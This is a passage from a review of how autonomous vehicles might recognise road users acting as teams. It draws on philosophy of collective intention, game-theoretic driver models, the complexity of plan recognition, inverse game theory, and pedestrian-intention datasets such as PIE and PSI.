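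Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, look instead at the reasoning that leads to the intention. Someone reasoning as an individual asks, "What should I do?", while someone reasoning as a member of a team asks, "What should we do?", works out which combination of actions is best for the group, and does their own part of it. This works if everyone identifies with the group, and if this fact, the group's goal and the best combination of actions are all common knowledge. An intention formed through such *team reasoning* is collective, although it is in one person's mind.

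### The equilibrium objection

Gold and Sugden object that several of the other accounts would treat far too much behaviour as joint. Their main example is the Hawk-Dove game. The table applies its payoffs to two drivers who meet on a narrow road and can squeeze past each other if both slow down. Driver 1's payoff comes first.

| | Driver 2 slows down | Driver 2 keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 slows down** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
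| **Driver 1 keeps going** | 3, 0 | −5, −5 |

In a *Nash equilibrium*, nobody can do better by changing only their own action. This game has two equilibria in which each driver makes a definite choice, and in both, one driver keeps going while the other slows down. Suppose everyone in the area knows that the driver going uphill keeps going, and that this is driver 1. Driver 1 then intends to keep going and driver 2 intends to slow down. Each expects the other to do this, and each knows what the other expects. According to Gold and Sugden, this is enough for a collective intention under the core of Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller's account, yet the two drivers are only avoiding a crash.

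Searle could answer that the drivers aren't cooperating towards a collective goal, but Gold and Sugden object that he doesn't analyse "cooperation". Bratman has a better reply. He requires each person to want the other's intention to succeed, rather than just planning around it, and to be willing to help in at least some circumstances if a problem arises. If driver 2 gets stuck on the verge, nothing in the game gives driver 1 a reason to stop, whereas two friends moving house in two vans would stop for each other.

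Gold and Sugden consider this reply incomplete because it relies on an intuitive understanding of cooperation, which the account was supposed to explain. That is a fair criticism of a definition, but it matters less for predicting what drivers will do, because willingness to help affects behaviour.

Their own solution is that the intentions of driver 1 and driver 2 aren't collective, because each driver asked what "I" should do. The same behaviour can therefore be intended individually or collectively. Suppose two friends in separate cars have lost each other, and each can stop at either of two service stations. Meeting at the better one is worth 2 to each of them, meeting at the other is worth 1, and missing each other is worth nothing. Both meetings are equilibria, and standard game theory can't show that rational players should choose the better one, because going there is best only if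 the other person goes there too. Yet Gold and Sugden report an experiment with two such games in which 54 of 56 students chose the better option in each.

Team reasoning easily explains why both friends choose the better station. But a friend who reasons individually, and thinks the other is equally likely to go to either station, will also choose the better one. An observer who sees both cars parked there therefore can't tell which kind of reasoning the friends used.

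### Best responses and social value orientation

In the game-theoretic approach, each driver chooses a *best response* to the others, and the predicted outcome is an equilibrium. The simplest versions assume that drivers care only about their own journeys, which makes it hard to explain why anyone lets another car in.

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, address this with social value orientation, which they take from psychology and express as an angle φ. If r₁ is the driver's own reward and r₂ is the other driver's, the driver maximises

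g₁ = cos(φ₁) × r₁ + sin(φ₁) × r₂

Suppose that a driver on a motorway could open a gap for a merging car, at a cost of 1 to the driver and a benefit of 3 to the other. If staying put is worth 0 to both, the formula gives these invented numbers:

| Orientation | φ | Value of opening the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 90° | 3.0 |
| Prosocial | 45° | 1.4 |
| Egoistic | 0° | −1.0 |
| Competitive | −45° | −2.8 |

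Only the altruistic and prosocial drivers open the gap. The software estimates a real driver's angle by predicting a path for each candidate angle and checking which prediction is closest to the path the driver took. It then solves the game for all the cars at once, which gives a forecast for the other cars and a plan for the ego vehicle.

Schwarting and colleagues tested the forecasts on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. Compared with a baseline that treated other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes, modelling the merge as a game between egoists reduced the error by 5 per cent. Using the best fixed angle for each driver reduced it by 18 per cent, and updating the angle during the merge by 25 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the angle rather than from the game alone. The study also found that merging drivers were more competitive than drivers already in the lane.

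It is less clear what the angle measures. In one recorded merge, the driver in the lane first appeared egoistic and left no gap, then became more prosocial and dropped back, then became egoistic again once the other car was in. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes social value orientation as a stable personality trait, which is hard to reconcile with changes over a few seconds. The estimated angle may be better understood as a useful summary of what the driver is doing at the moment.

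To infer whether a driver will yield, Wang and colleagues calculate the angle from how far the ego vehicle and the other car have each just moved. If both have moved 10 metres, the other driver's angle is 45 degrees. If the other driver has slowed down and moved only 5 metres, it rises to 63 degrees, whatever the reason for slowing. Their model also uses the cars' relative distance, speed and acceleration, which may correct some of the errors this causes.

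A driver who opens a gap may be cooperating or just in no hurry. *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario* (2023) therefore uses separate hidden parameters for personal goals and cooperativeness, though the same movements may fit several combinations of the two.

A fully prosocial driver still isn't reasoning as a member of a team, because the weights are one person's preferences. Gold and Sugden make the same point about altruism in general. If the two friends looking for a service station are both prosocial, the formula gives a value of 2.8 for meeting at the better one and 1.4 for meeting at the other. Both are still equilibria, so caring more about each other doesn't determine where the friends should go.

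Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers’ behavior*, object that game-theoretic models assume drivers are rational and don't communicate, neither of which is true of people merging. In their own model, each driver has a plan and a belief about where the other car is going, based on how it moves. Drivers change their plans mainly when the risk of a collision exceeds a personal threshold. They tested the model against nine pairs of people in a simple simulator without steering, and it reproduced who went first, the gaps they left and how they changed speed. The simulated drivers crashed 29 times in 990 runs, compared with 28 for the human drivers. The simulated drivers communicate, but each has only their own plan, so communication alone doesn't make a merge a joint action.

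### Estimating the other driver's costs

While the ego vehicle is estimating another driver's priorities, that driver is also estimating the ego vehicle's. *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games* (Soltanian and Zhang, 2025) shows what can happen when software doesn't account for this. In the paper's simulations, each car has a penalty for being too close to the other, and this penalty is multiplied by a number θ. A car with a low θ drives aggressively, and neither car is given the other's θ.

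A common way to estimate another car's θ is to predict what that car would do for a given value, compare this with what it did, and adjust the value. But the prediction also depends on what the other car believes, and the usual shortcut is to assume the other car already knows the first car's θ. Suppose a blue car is aggressive and a red car keeps coming towards it. The red car may be aggressive too, or it may not have realised yet that the blue car won't yield. The shortcut ignores the second possibility.

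In N-PACE, the method Soltanian and Zhang propose, each car estimates the other's θ and what the other currently thinks the first car's θ is, updating both estimates after every move. In a simulated lane merge, the blue car had a θ of 5 and the red car a θ of 80, and each began by assuming that the other's was 100, the most cautious value. The cars collided when they used the shortcut, but with N-PACE the red car yielded, slightly later than it would have if both had known each other's θ.

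In 300 simulated meetings at an intersection, the shortcut led to 12 collisions and N-PACE led to 4. Soltanian and Zhang then added a penalty for being misjudged, which gave each car a reason to move in a way that revealed its θ. With enough weight, this penalty eliminated the collisions.

These results apply most directly to two automated cars running the same software, because N-PACE assumes that each car knows how the other learns and what the other initially believed. Soltanian and Zhang acknowledge that this may not be known for people. A car using N-PACE also reveals its θ because doing so serves its own objective, whereas in a convoy B has a duty to signal to A even after B has got everything they wanted from it.

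### Five cases

The joint-intention and best-response approaches often lead to the same forecast when nothing disrupts a group, but they are more likely to differ when something delays, separates or stops one of its members.

Two drivers at a four-way stop don't need a joint intention. Schwarting and colleagues use the four-way stop as an example of a leader–follower game, in which the driver who arrives first chooses and the other responds. If both arrive together, it may be unclear who leads. Ren, Elliott and colleagues (2019) point out in *How Shall I Drive?* that when two unaggressive drivers meet at an intersection without a stop sign, either of them yielding is an equilibrium. The autonomous vehicle therefore has to estimate what the other driver expects it to do. The paper cites a Waymo car that got stuck at an intersection because drivers on the other road never quite stopped, which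 the car interpreted as a sign that they wanted to go first.

If one driver waves and the other nods, the two may briefly have a joint commitment, since Smith and Cohen show that a request followed by a confirmation can create one. The driver who waved should then wait, or make any change of mind clear. A best-response model can also predict that this driver will wait, by treating the wave as evidence, so choosing between the two accounts wouldn't change when the ego vehicle should go.

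Cyclists riding together can look just like strangers who happen to be riding side by side. Butterfill (2016), in *Joint Action*, compares two sisters cycling to school together with two such strangers. Both pairs have to coordinate to avoid colliding, but the sisters' actions share a single goal, that both of them get to school. An ego vehicle overtaking either pair should leave the same space, but the difference matters if a traffic light changes when only one rider has got through. The strangers will probably separate, while the second sister may hurry across or the first may stop and wait. An ego vehicle about to turn across their path should allow for this before the second sister speeds up. A model that estimates each rider's aggressiveness from movement would have little evidence of hers until then.

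In a convoy, the rear driver may close a gap that the ego vehicle wants to enter. A model based on social value orientation would probably classify that driver as egoistic, so the ego vehicle would stay out, which is also the right decision if it recognises the convoy. But if the front car then takes an exit, a convoy member may brake hard to follow it, whereas an egoist has no reason to. Modelling the rear driver as more concerned for others wouldn't solve this, because Schwarting and colleagues represent each driver's social value orientation with a single angle, and this driver is considerate towards the car in front but not towards the ego vehicle. It would also be wrong to explain the driver's behaviour as selfish, because the driver was trying not to get lost.

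**A funeral procession** fits some of the philosophical accounts better than others, but the choice between them matters little for driving. Many of the mourners may be strangers who know only that they should follow the car in front. Gilbert could say that they express readiness by joining the line with their headlights on, but it is doubtful that they have the interlocking intentions that Bratman requires. The procession might even be a custom like the one on the narrow road, in which everyone does what the others expect. On any of these accounts, the ego vehicle should wait for the last car where custom or law lets processions pass unbroken. It must not treat the cars separately, because it would then expect a turn after each one and conclude that one driver after another is unusually aggressive. Highway patrol cars that slow a whole freeway together could cause a similar mistake.

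Concern for another person explains the most when the pair is a parent and child. If the child bolts, the child has abandoned whatever the two were doing together, but the parent will still run after them. A model in which the parent puts a very high weight on the child's safety predicts this without any joint intention. It also doesn't assume that a five-year-old has the layered beliefs that several of the philosophical accounts require.

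That weight is hard to estimate in time. In a simulated merge by Schwarting and colleagues, the estimate of the other driver's angle was poor until the cars were interacting strongly. A parent and child standing at the kerb may give no such evidence until the child is already in the road. The ego vehicle would have to recognise them as a pair earlier, from cues such as held hands, and slow down before either moves.

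## Formal results: why joint intentions are harder to infer

Better sensors would help the ego vehicle notice that the parent and child are holding hands, but some obstacles to recognising them as a pair are mathematical and would remain even if the vehicle saw every movement perfectly.

### What separate forecasts leave open

Suppose the parent and the child each have a 0.5 probability of crossing in the next few seconds. Exactly one crosses half the time if they decide independently, but never if they always act together. Data on how often each crosses can't show which case is true.

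Once the parent steps out, the child's probability of crossing is still 0.5 if the two are independent, but it is 1 if they are together. An ego vehicle that assigns equal probability to the two cases should estimate the child's probability of crossing at 0.75.

For two people, the separate forecasts leave only one number undetermined, the probability that both cross, which could be anything from 0 to 0.5 in this example. Given that probability, the ego vehicle can calculate the rest of the joint table. For eight people who may each cross or wait, the separate forecasts supply 8 numbers, but a full joint forecast needs 255.

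If a pair would cross together half the time and two independent people a quarter of the time, seeing the two cross together raises the probability that they are a pair only from 1/2 to 2/3. Two strangers waiting for the same gap in traffic might also set off together every time. Under Albrecht and Stone's definition of independence, the strangers' choices are independent once the observer takes the gap into account. But the observer has to know about the gap, and the ego vehicle may not see everything that people at the kerb can see.

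### Counting the possible teams

Suppose there are eight road users around a junction, each with four possible goals. Software that treats them separately, as IGP2 does, needs 32 goal probabilities. If some of them may be acting together, the software also has to consider who is with whom. There are 4,140 ways to divide eight road users into teams, counting someone alone as a team of one. If each team pursues one of the four goals, a division into k teams allows 4^k combinations of goals:

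| Number of teams | Ways to form them | Goal combinations for each | Hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 127 | 16 | 2,032 |
| 3 | 966 | 64 | 61,824 |
| 4 | 1,701 | 256 | 435,456 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 1,024 | 1,075,200 |
| 6 | 266 | 4,096 | 1,089,536 |
| 7 | 28 | 16,384 | 458,752 |
| 8 | 1 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| **Total** | **4,140** | | **3,188,340** |

A ninth road user would raise the number of separate goal probabilities to 36 and the number of team-and-goal hypotheses to more than 30 million.

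A problem with many hypotheses can still be easy if some method finds the best one quickly without examining all the others. Banerjee, Kraemer and Lyle (2010), in *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition*, showed that probably no method for inferring team plans is fast in every case. In their version of the problem, the recogniser receives a table of observed actions, with a column for each agent and a row for each time step, and a library of team plans. Each plan is a smaller table of the same kind and has a value. The recogniser must decide whether plans from the library can account for every observed action exactly once, with a total value of at least a given number.

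They proved that this problem is *NP-complete*. A computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but no known method finds the answer in every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In the proof, every agent has a unique sequence of actions, and the library contains one plan for each possible team. The recogniser then has to choose teams so that each agent belongs to exactly one, which is a classic NP-complete problem called *exact cover*. Each agent's behaviour is unambiguous in this construction, so the difficulty comes entirely from fitting the teams together.

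The result holds even if the library spells out every plan in full and every plan is for a team of three. With a single agent and a library written out in full, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer (2015) later showed in *The Complexity of Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* that when the number of agents can vary, the problem is NP-complete even with a single time step.

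These results describe the worst case as the number of agents grows, so a car's computer may still be able to handle a junction with eight road users. Some restricted versions of the problem are also easier. *New Algorithms and Hardness Results For Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer, 2011) gives polynomial-time methods for teams that don't change and have at most two members. Such teams would include many parents with one child, and the size limit would reduce the number of ways to divide eight road users into teams from 4,140 to 764. But when teams can change over time, the problem is NP-complete again, even if the social links between agents form a simple chain. Pedestrians often form and leave groups while crossing.

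A car also has to recognise a team while the team is still acting. In *Team Plan Recognition*, Rieffer-Champlin (2023) reviewed seven recent logic-based methods and found only one designed to work during the activity rather than afterwards.

### MAGR-BB

*Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi, 2026) presents MAGR-BB, a recogniser that works during the activity and builds very few complete hypotheses. BB stands for *branch and bound*, a search method that discards a whole group of options once it can prove that none is good enough.

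Thomas and colleagues first train a neural network to act as a member of any given team with any given goal. To score a team T and a goal g, the software calculates how probable the network finds each action that the team's members actually took, and adds up the logarithms:

S(T, g) = Σ log P(action | scene, T, g, teammates' actions)

The sum runs over all time steps and all members of the team. The teammates' actions are those the network has already processed in the same time step, so the score can reflect coordination within the team. A minimum probability of 10⁻¹⁰ keeps one seemingly impossible action from ruling out a hypothesis. The score of a complete hypothesis is the sum of its teams' scores.

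This sum makes the pruning possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software is watching the parent, the child and a cyclist, and keeps only the best hypothesis. If the parent and child are a team and the cyclist is alone, the best goals give scores of −2 and −1, or −3 in total. If the child and cyclist are a team and the parent is alone, the best goals give −6 and −4. Every hypothesis with this second division must score −10 or less, which is below −3, so the software can drop them all without combining any goals. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so scores never rise as more actions come in. An upper limit from an earlier time step is therefore still valid, and the software can often skip a division without rescoring it.

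In the test, four simulated agents stacked blocks in two teams of two. There were six ways to assign the agents to the teams and 1,092 possible stacks for each team, giving 6 × 1,092² = 7,154,784 hypotheses. MAGR-BB kept the ten best, and at the last step it built only ten complete hypotheses. Throughout each run, its top choice matched that of an exhaustive search. By the end of every run, it had identified the right teams and goals, although there were only five runs at each of four noise levels.

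Total runtime fell by a factor of only 2.43 to 2.91, because the software still had to score individual teams with their possible goals. Pruning reduced that work by about half at most noise levels and by 39 per cent at the highest. MAGR-BB had the right teams after 1.6 steps on average, but needed 6.4 to 7.2 steps to get the goals right as well, in runs that lasted only 7.0 to 8.4 steps, which would be too late for a car. The teams were probably easier to tell apart than they would be on a street, because each had its own set of blocks.

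The pruning is valid only if a team's score doesn't depend on what the other teams want, and in traffic it does. A cyclist who slows down is behaving sensibly if the parent and child want to cross, but oddly if they are waiting for a bus. The cyclist's score can reflect where the pair are standing, because that is part of the scene, but not their goal. If a designer added the goal, the total would no longer be a sum of separate team scores, and the software might discard the correct hypothesis. A designer could make the pruning safe again by assuming, for each team, whichever goals of the others would best explain its behaviour, but the limits would be looser and the software would discard fewer hypotheses. Thomas and colleagues leave shared resources and partly hidden scenes to future work.

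### One movement, several explanations

Even unlimited computing power wouldn't always reveal why people acted as they did. Suppose two drivers meet at a narrow gap between parked cars on a hill, and driver 1, who is going uphill, goes first. Here are four possible explanations, with what each would predict if the same drivers met again with their directions reversed:

| Why driver 1 went first | Who goes first next time |
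|---|---|
| Driver 1 is selfish | Driver 1 |
| Driver 2 is courteous | Driver 1 |
| By local custom, uphill traffic goes first | Driver 2 |
| Driver 2 flashed the headlights and driver 1 accepted | Whoever gets the signal |

The second meeting can let an observer distinguish custom from personality. To distinguish selfishness from courtesy, the observer would have to see at least one of the drivers meet someone else.

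This problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning when an observer tries to recover the rewards of several agents at once. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse what an observer can learn from a single Nash equilibrium. At the gap, each driver can go or wait, so there are four outcomes and eight payoffs. If driver 1 goes and driver 2 waits, an observer who assumes equilibrium learns only that driver 1 does at least as well by going as by waiting when driver 2 waits, and that driver 2 does at least as well by waiting as by going when driver 1 goes. The other four payoffs appear in neither comparison and could take any value. One of them is driver 1's payoff if both go, so the observer learns nothing about how much driver 1 would mind a crash.

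Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate the problem with the *stag hunt*, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for hares. In the usual version, hunting the stag is worthwhile only if the other hunter does it too. But an observer who sees both hunt the stag can't tell whether those are the payoffs or whether the stag is the better choice whatever the other does. Similarly, a child who crosses beside a parent may be willing to cross only with the parent, or may have been about to cross anyway. An observer can't tell which until the parent stays behind.

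More data of the same kind wouldn't solve this. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) notes that many payoffs fit even if the observer knows the equilibrium exactly, and therefore estimates the whole set.

An observer can learn more by assuming that people choose noisily, taking better actions more often but not always. How often someone chooses each action then indicates how much better it is than the others. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, everyone responds in this noisy way to everyone else. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for recovering the payoffs in zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose that the players have m and n possible actions and that the payoff is a weighted sum of d known features. The observed frequencies then provide m + n − 2 linear equations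 for the d weights, and the weights are unique if and only if d of these equations are linearly independent.

Two drivers who can each go or wait provide only two equations, so an observer could recover at most two weights. The observer also has to know how noisy the drivers' choices are, though *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) tries to infer this noise together with the rewards. A more basic difficulty is that driving isn't zero-sum, because a crash is bad for both drivers.

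Freihaut and Ramponi find that rewards generally can't be recovered without further assumptions, even from noisy play. A reward may depend on a combination of actions, while each person's behaviour shows only how good their own actions are on average, given what the others tend to do. The rewards can be recovered, up to a constant, in a zero-sum game where the reward is a sum of two terms, each depending on only one player's action. But then neither player's preferences depend on what the other does, which rules out wanting to avoid a collision or to cross only if your parent does. Such dependence is what would distinguish a pair from two individuals.

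A similar limit applies to methods that estimate weights for a fixed list of features. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026), which includes a traffic simulation application, assumes that each player's utility is a weighted sum of known features. If the list has no feature for staying with a companion, the method can represent that preference only through other features.

Observers can also learn from how someone behaves with different people. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, calculate how much variation this requires. In their model, an economist watches a firm whose payoff may depend on what its rivals do, and compares settings in which the rivals behave differently. If there are M possible situations and the payoff can depend on the rivals' actions in K independent ways, the number of settings needed is

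(M × K − 1) / (M − 1), rounded up.

With two situations and one rival who either enters a market or stays out, that makes three settings. If the payoffs are otherwise unrestricted, the economist also needs to see the firm under at least two different sets of rules for how actions change the situation.

Even with enough settings, the answer may be unusable. A rival who enters with probability 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 in three settings would satisfy the formula but reveal almost nothing. Liu and Lin show that the problem is much worse when a payoff depends on two rivals jointly. If the rivals' behaviour varies by a small amount η, the effect of a single rival shows up in proportion to η, but a joint effect of two rivals only in proportion to η². With a tenth of the variation, the economist needs about 100 times as much data to measure the first effect and 10,000 times as much to measure the second.

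In Liu and Lin's airline data, Southwest was active in 95.4 per cent of cases, so there was little variation to learn from. The best-measured effect that depended on the rival had an uncertainty range about six times as wide as the whole range of observed behaviour. Traffic may pose the same problem. If nearly every driver at a crossing stops for pedestrians, recordings will contain little evidence of what a child does when the parent crosses and a car doesn't stop. Liu and Lin also assume that the rivals' private reasons for acting are independent, which would be false if the rivals were secretly a team.

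A planner doesn't always need to know the true rewards. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims for a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses as the true one, although it shows that even this can be impossible when the observer sees only one fixed pair of strategies. This weaker aim makes sense for prediction, because the ego vehicle doesn't need to distinguish selfishness from courtesy if both lead to the same movements in every situation it will meet. But if the vehicle tells a passenger that the other driver was being selfish, that explanation may be wrong even if all its forecasts were right.

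### Beliefs about other people's goals

The methods above usually assume that the people in a scene know each other's objectives and only the observer doesn't. Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, describe how this assumption can fail. A blue car wants to move into the lane that a red car occupies. Each driver is wrong about which lane the other wants, so both drive too cautiously and neither makes progress. An observer who assumes that they understand each other may conclude that both want to stay in their lanes, and will then fail to predict a lane change by either car.

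Khan and colleagues' observer therefore estimates each driver's objective and also what each driver thinks the others' objectives are. For eight road users, that means 64 sets of parameters instead of 8. The best fit is also harder to find, because the error is *non-convex* even in a simple class of games with linear motion and quadratic costs. A method that keeps making small improvements may settle on an explanation that isn't the best one. Khan and colleagues also derive a minimum error for an observer that ignores mistaken beliefs. This minimum depends on how much the drivers' views of the situation differ.

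Some beliefs do not affect behaviour, so observers cannot infer them from it. For example, the red car might drive the same way whatever it believes the blue car's goal is. This is a particular problem for joint intentions, because many philosophical accounts of them require common knowledge or mutual belief. Adding a third level, for what people think others believe, would increase the number of parameter sets from 64 to 512, and most of the extra beliefs would not affect how anyone walks.

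### The ego vehicle's effect on what it sees

Khan and colleagues' observer could be a city regulator studying traffic from outside. The ego vehicle is part of the scene, and if it models itself and the pedestrians as cooperating, it can mistake its own behavior for evidence about their goals. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, identify this error in earlier work on robot assistants. An assistant that hasn't moved yet may take its own inactivity as evidence that the human's goal requires no help.

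The same error can occur at the kerb, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the software assumes that the car has a 90 per cent chance of braking in any given second if the pair want to cross, and a 10 per cent chance if they don't. It starts with a 50 per cent probability that they want to cross. The car hasn't braked, perhaps because its planner is still uncertain. If the software counts this as evidence, that probability falls to 10 per cent after one second and about 1 per cent after two, although the pedestrians have done nothing, and the car then has even less reason to brake.

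An outside observer can correctly use the likelihood of both parties' actions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an observer inside the scene use only the likelihood of the human's actions and treat its own actions as *interventions*, meaning things it did rather than evidence it observed. The probability in the example would then stay at 50 per cent until the parent or child did something informative.

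The ego vehicle still has to consider how its own driving affects the pedestrians it observes. A parent who holds a child back from an approaching car may want to cross just as much as before. The vehicle's driving also limits what it can learn. If it always stops early, it will never observe whether the pair would have waited, and if it never slows down, it will seldom observe who accepts an offer to cross. Driving less predictably would provide more information, but it would be a poor way to treat pedestrians.

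### When the team is known

Much of the difficulty disappears if the observer already knows who is in the team. Recognising the team's goal can then be easier than recognising each member's goal separately.

Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing*, demonstrated this with a simulated evacuation by a team of 11 to 20 software agents, eight of them helicopter pilots. Their system, OVERSEER, had to infer what every agent was doing from the messages the agents sent one another, but they sent only about one message for every 20 changes of activity. When the system tracked each agent separately, its average accuracy was below 4 per cent.

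Kaminka and colleagues then had the system assume that the team was *coherent*, meaning that its members agreed on which joint plan they were carrying out. A message from one helicopter was then evidence about all the others. With M possible plans and N agents, the number of coherent hypotheses is proportional to M, whatever the size of the team, but allowing disagreement makes the number grow as M^N. Ten plans and eight agents give about ten coherent hypotheses, compared with about 100 million if disagreement is allowed. Average accuracy rose to 84 per cent, though some of the improvement came from knowing the agents' roles and predicting when they would send messages.

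Knowing which agents form a team can also remove the need to work out what each member believes about the others. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2023) treats a human and a robot as a *group agent*, a single mind with one goal and one plan for both bodies. Inverse planning then works much as it does for an individual, except that the plan includes both agents' actions. In an experiment, 120 people watched animations of such a team collecting coloured gems and judged which gem it was after. The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with their judgments.

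*Imagined We* is a related account of how the members themselves might coordinate. Each member imagines the group as a single agent, infers what "we" want from what we have done so far, and acts accordingly. This resembles Gold and Sugden's team reasoning, except that the members may have to infer the group's goal. Composable Team Hierarchies, which models how observers infer who is cooperating with whom, also uses group agents.

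If the ego vehicle at the junction with eight road users knew that the parent and child were a pair and that everyone else was alone, it would have seven goals to infer. That takes 28 probabilities, four fewer than treating everyone separately. But it rarely knows this at the start. Kaminka and colleagues did because the people who deployed the agents had specified the teams and their plans. On a street, the closest equivalents are visible signs, such as held hands or police escort markings.

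More dangerously, a model that assumes coherence can't represent group members doing different things when they are supposed to act together. Kaminka and colleagues accepted this limitation in exchange for speed, and their system could sometimes still detect that something had gone wrong. But with a parent and child at the kerb, such a model leaves out the possibility that the child runs into the road while the parent stands still.

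The ego vehicle could allow some probability that the two are acting separately. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that they are a pair, and each still has a 0.5 probability of crossing. The probability that the child crosses alone is then 0.1 × 0.25, or 2.5 per cent. A planner like IGP2, which draws 30 possible futures each second, would include that case less than once per second on average. Because the case is so serious, it would be safer to add it deliberately than to rely on chance.

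## Recorded traffic: intention labels and joint forecasts

Recorded traffic is the obvious source for an ego vehicle's estimates, such as a 90 per cent probability that two people at a kerb are a pair. Recordings show how often people cross and how often they cross together, but somebody has to label their intentions afterwards. The labelling methods differ across four datasets, JAAD, PIE, PSI and LOKI, and what a program learns to predict depends on whose labels it trains on.

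### Crossing and wanting to cross

For *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)*, Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos (2016) took 346 clips of 5 to 15 seconds from about 240 hours of driving, mostly in Kremenchuk, Ukraine. They tagged what pedestrians and drivers visibly did, such as looking, slowing down, waving or crossing. In one clip, a woman starts across a car park without looking, then checks for cars, sees the driver yielding and carries on. Annotators can apply such tags without guessing what she wanted. York University's *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD) Dataset* page lists 495 pedestrians who cross and 191 who don't.

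JAAD also labels intention, but it uses a crude rule that marks bystanders who don't interact with the car as not intending to cross and everyone else as intending to. In *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024) conclude that these labels don't reflect what the pedestrians intended, and leave them out of their experiments. Both helped create JAAD, which makes their criticism somewhat more credible.

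For their next dataset, *PIE*, Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) filmed six hours of driving in downtown Toronto. They made a short clip of each of 1,842 pedestrians, ending it before viewers could see whether the person crossed. Observers answered the question "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" on a five-point scale. Five people watched every clip in a laboratory, and more than 700 people online supplied another ten answers per clip.

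The observers thought that 1,410 of the pedestrians wanted to cross. Of those, 512 crossed in front of the car and 898 did not. Two other people crossed although the observers hadn't thought they wanted to. York University's *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset* page gives slightly different counts, but in both sets nearly two thirds of the people who seemed to want to cross didn't do so in front of the car. Many may have waited for it to pass. The PIE label is named "intention", but the observers were asked about something closer to a desire.

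Rasouli and colleagues report very high agreement between observers, with an intraclass correlation of 0.97 in the laboratory and 0.93 online, where 1 is perfect. These figures describe the average of five or ten answers, which is steadier than any one of them. If r is the figure for an average of k answers, the figure for one person's answer is

r₁ = r / (k − (k − 1) × r)

which gives about 0.87 in the laboratory and 0.57 online. The averaged label may therefore be reliable even though one online observer's answer is only a moderate guide to another's. The hardest cases included people at the kerb who were busy with a phone, and people near a bus stop who might have been waiting for a bus.

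### Intentions that change within seconds

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2021) object in *PSI* that PIE mixes a general plan to cross the road with an intention to step out now. The plan usually lasts through the whole encounter, while the intention can change from second to second. PSI's label covers only the intention to cross in front of the ego vehicle before it arrives.

Jing and colleagues started with more than 70,000 encounters that 110 ordinary drivers had recorded over a year. They identified over 3,000 in which the car and the pedestrian would have collided if both had kept their speed and direction, and picked 196 of these at random. Between 9 and 24 people from a pool of 74 licensed drivers aged 19 to 77 annotated each 15-second video. They went through it frame by frame, choosing "cross", "not cross" or "not sure", and wrote down their reasons whenever their answer changed.

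PSI keeps every annotator's answer, so a program can learn that a case is unclear. In 58 per cent of the scenes, an average of fewer than a fifth of the annotators disagreed with the most common answer over the course of the video. But more than 30 per cent of the scenes included a moment when no answer had a majority.

*LOKI* (Girase, Gang and colleagues, 2021) covers more kinds of road user by going back to labels based on observable actions. Its 644 scenes from central Tokyo contain about 28,000 road users in eight classes, including cars, buses, pedestrians and cyclists. Each road user's "intention" is whatever it does 0.8 seconds later. If a car is moving now and stationary 0.8 seconds later, its labelled intention is to stop, even if the driver only braked because somebody pulled out. *LOKI* defines a road user's "goal" as its position at the end of a five-second forecast.

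| Dataset | Size | What the label records | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAAD | 346 clips, 686 pedestrians with behaviour tags | What the pedestrian did | Annotators watching the clip |
| PIE | 6 hours, 1,842 pedestrians | Whether the pedestrian seemed to want to cross | Average of 15 observers |
| PSI | 196 encounters | Whether the pedestrian seemed to intend to cross now | 9 to 24 annotators, frame by frame, with reasons |
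| LOKI | 644 scenes, about 28,000 road users | What the road user did 0.8 seconds later | The recorded future |

Intention labels improve path forecasts only modestly. In PIE, adding the estimated intention to a pedestrian's past positions reduced the squared error of the forecast path by 4 per cent, while adding the car's predicted speed reduced it by 10 per cent. In LOKI, predicting intentions as part of the forecast reduced the average error from 2.93 to 2.47 metres for vehicles changing lanes and from 0.61 to 0.56 metres for pedestrians. The benefit for pedestrians disappeared when only the best of 20 forecasts was scored. Girase and colleagues suggest that labels such as "crossing" and "waiting to cross" are too coarse and change too rarely to add much.

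### How accurate the predictions are

Most papers on "pedestrian intention prediction" predict whether a pedestrian will cross, not whether they intend to. Rasouli and Kotseruba found that, with few exceptions, authors use "intention" and "action" interchangeably. In the usual test, a program receives about half a second of video and predicts whether the person will cross in the next second or two.

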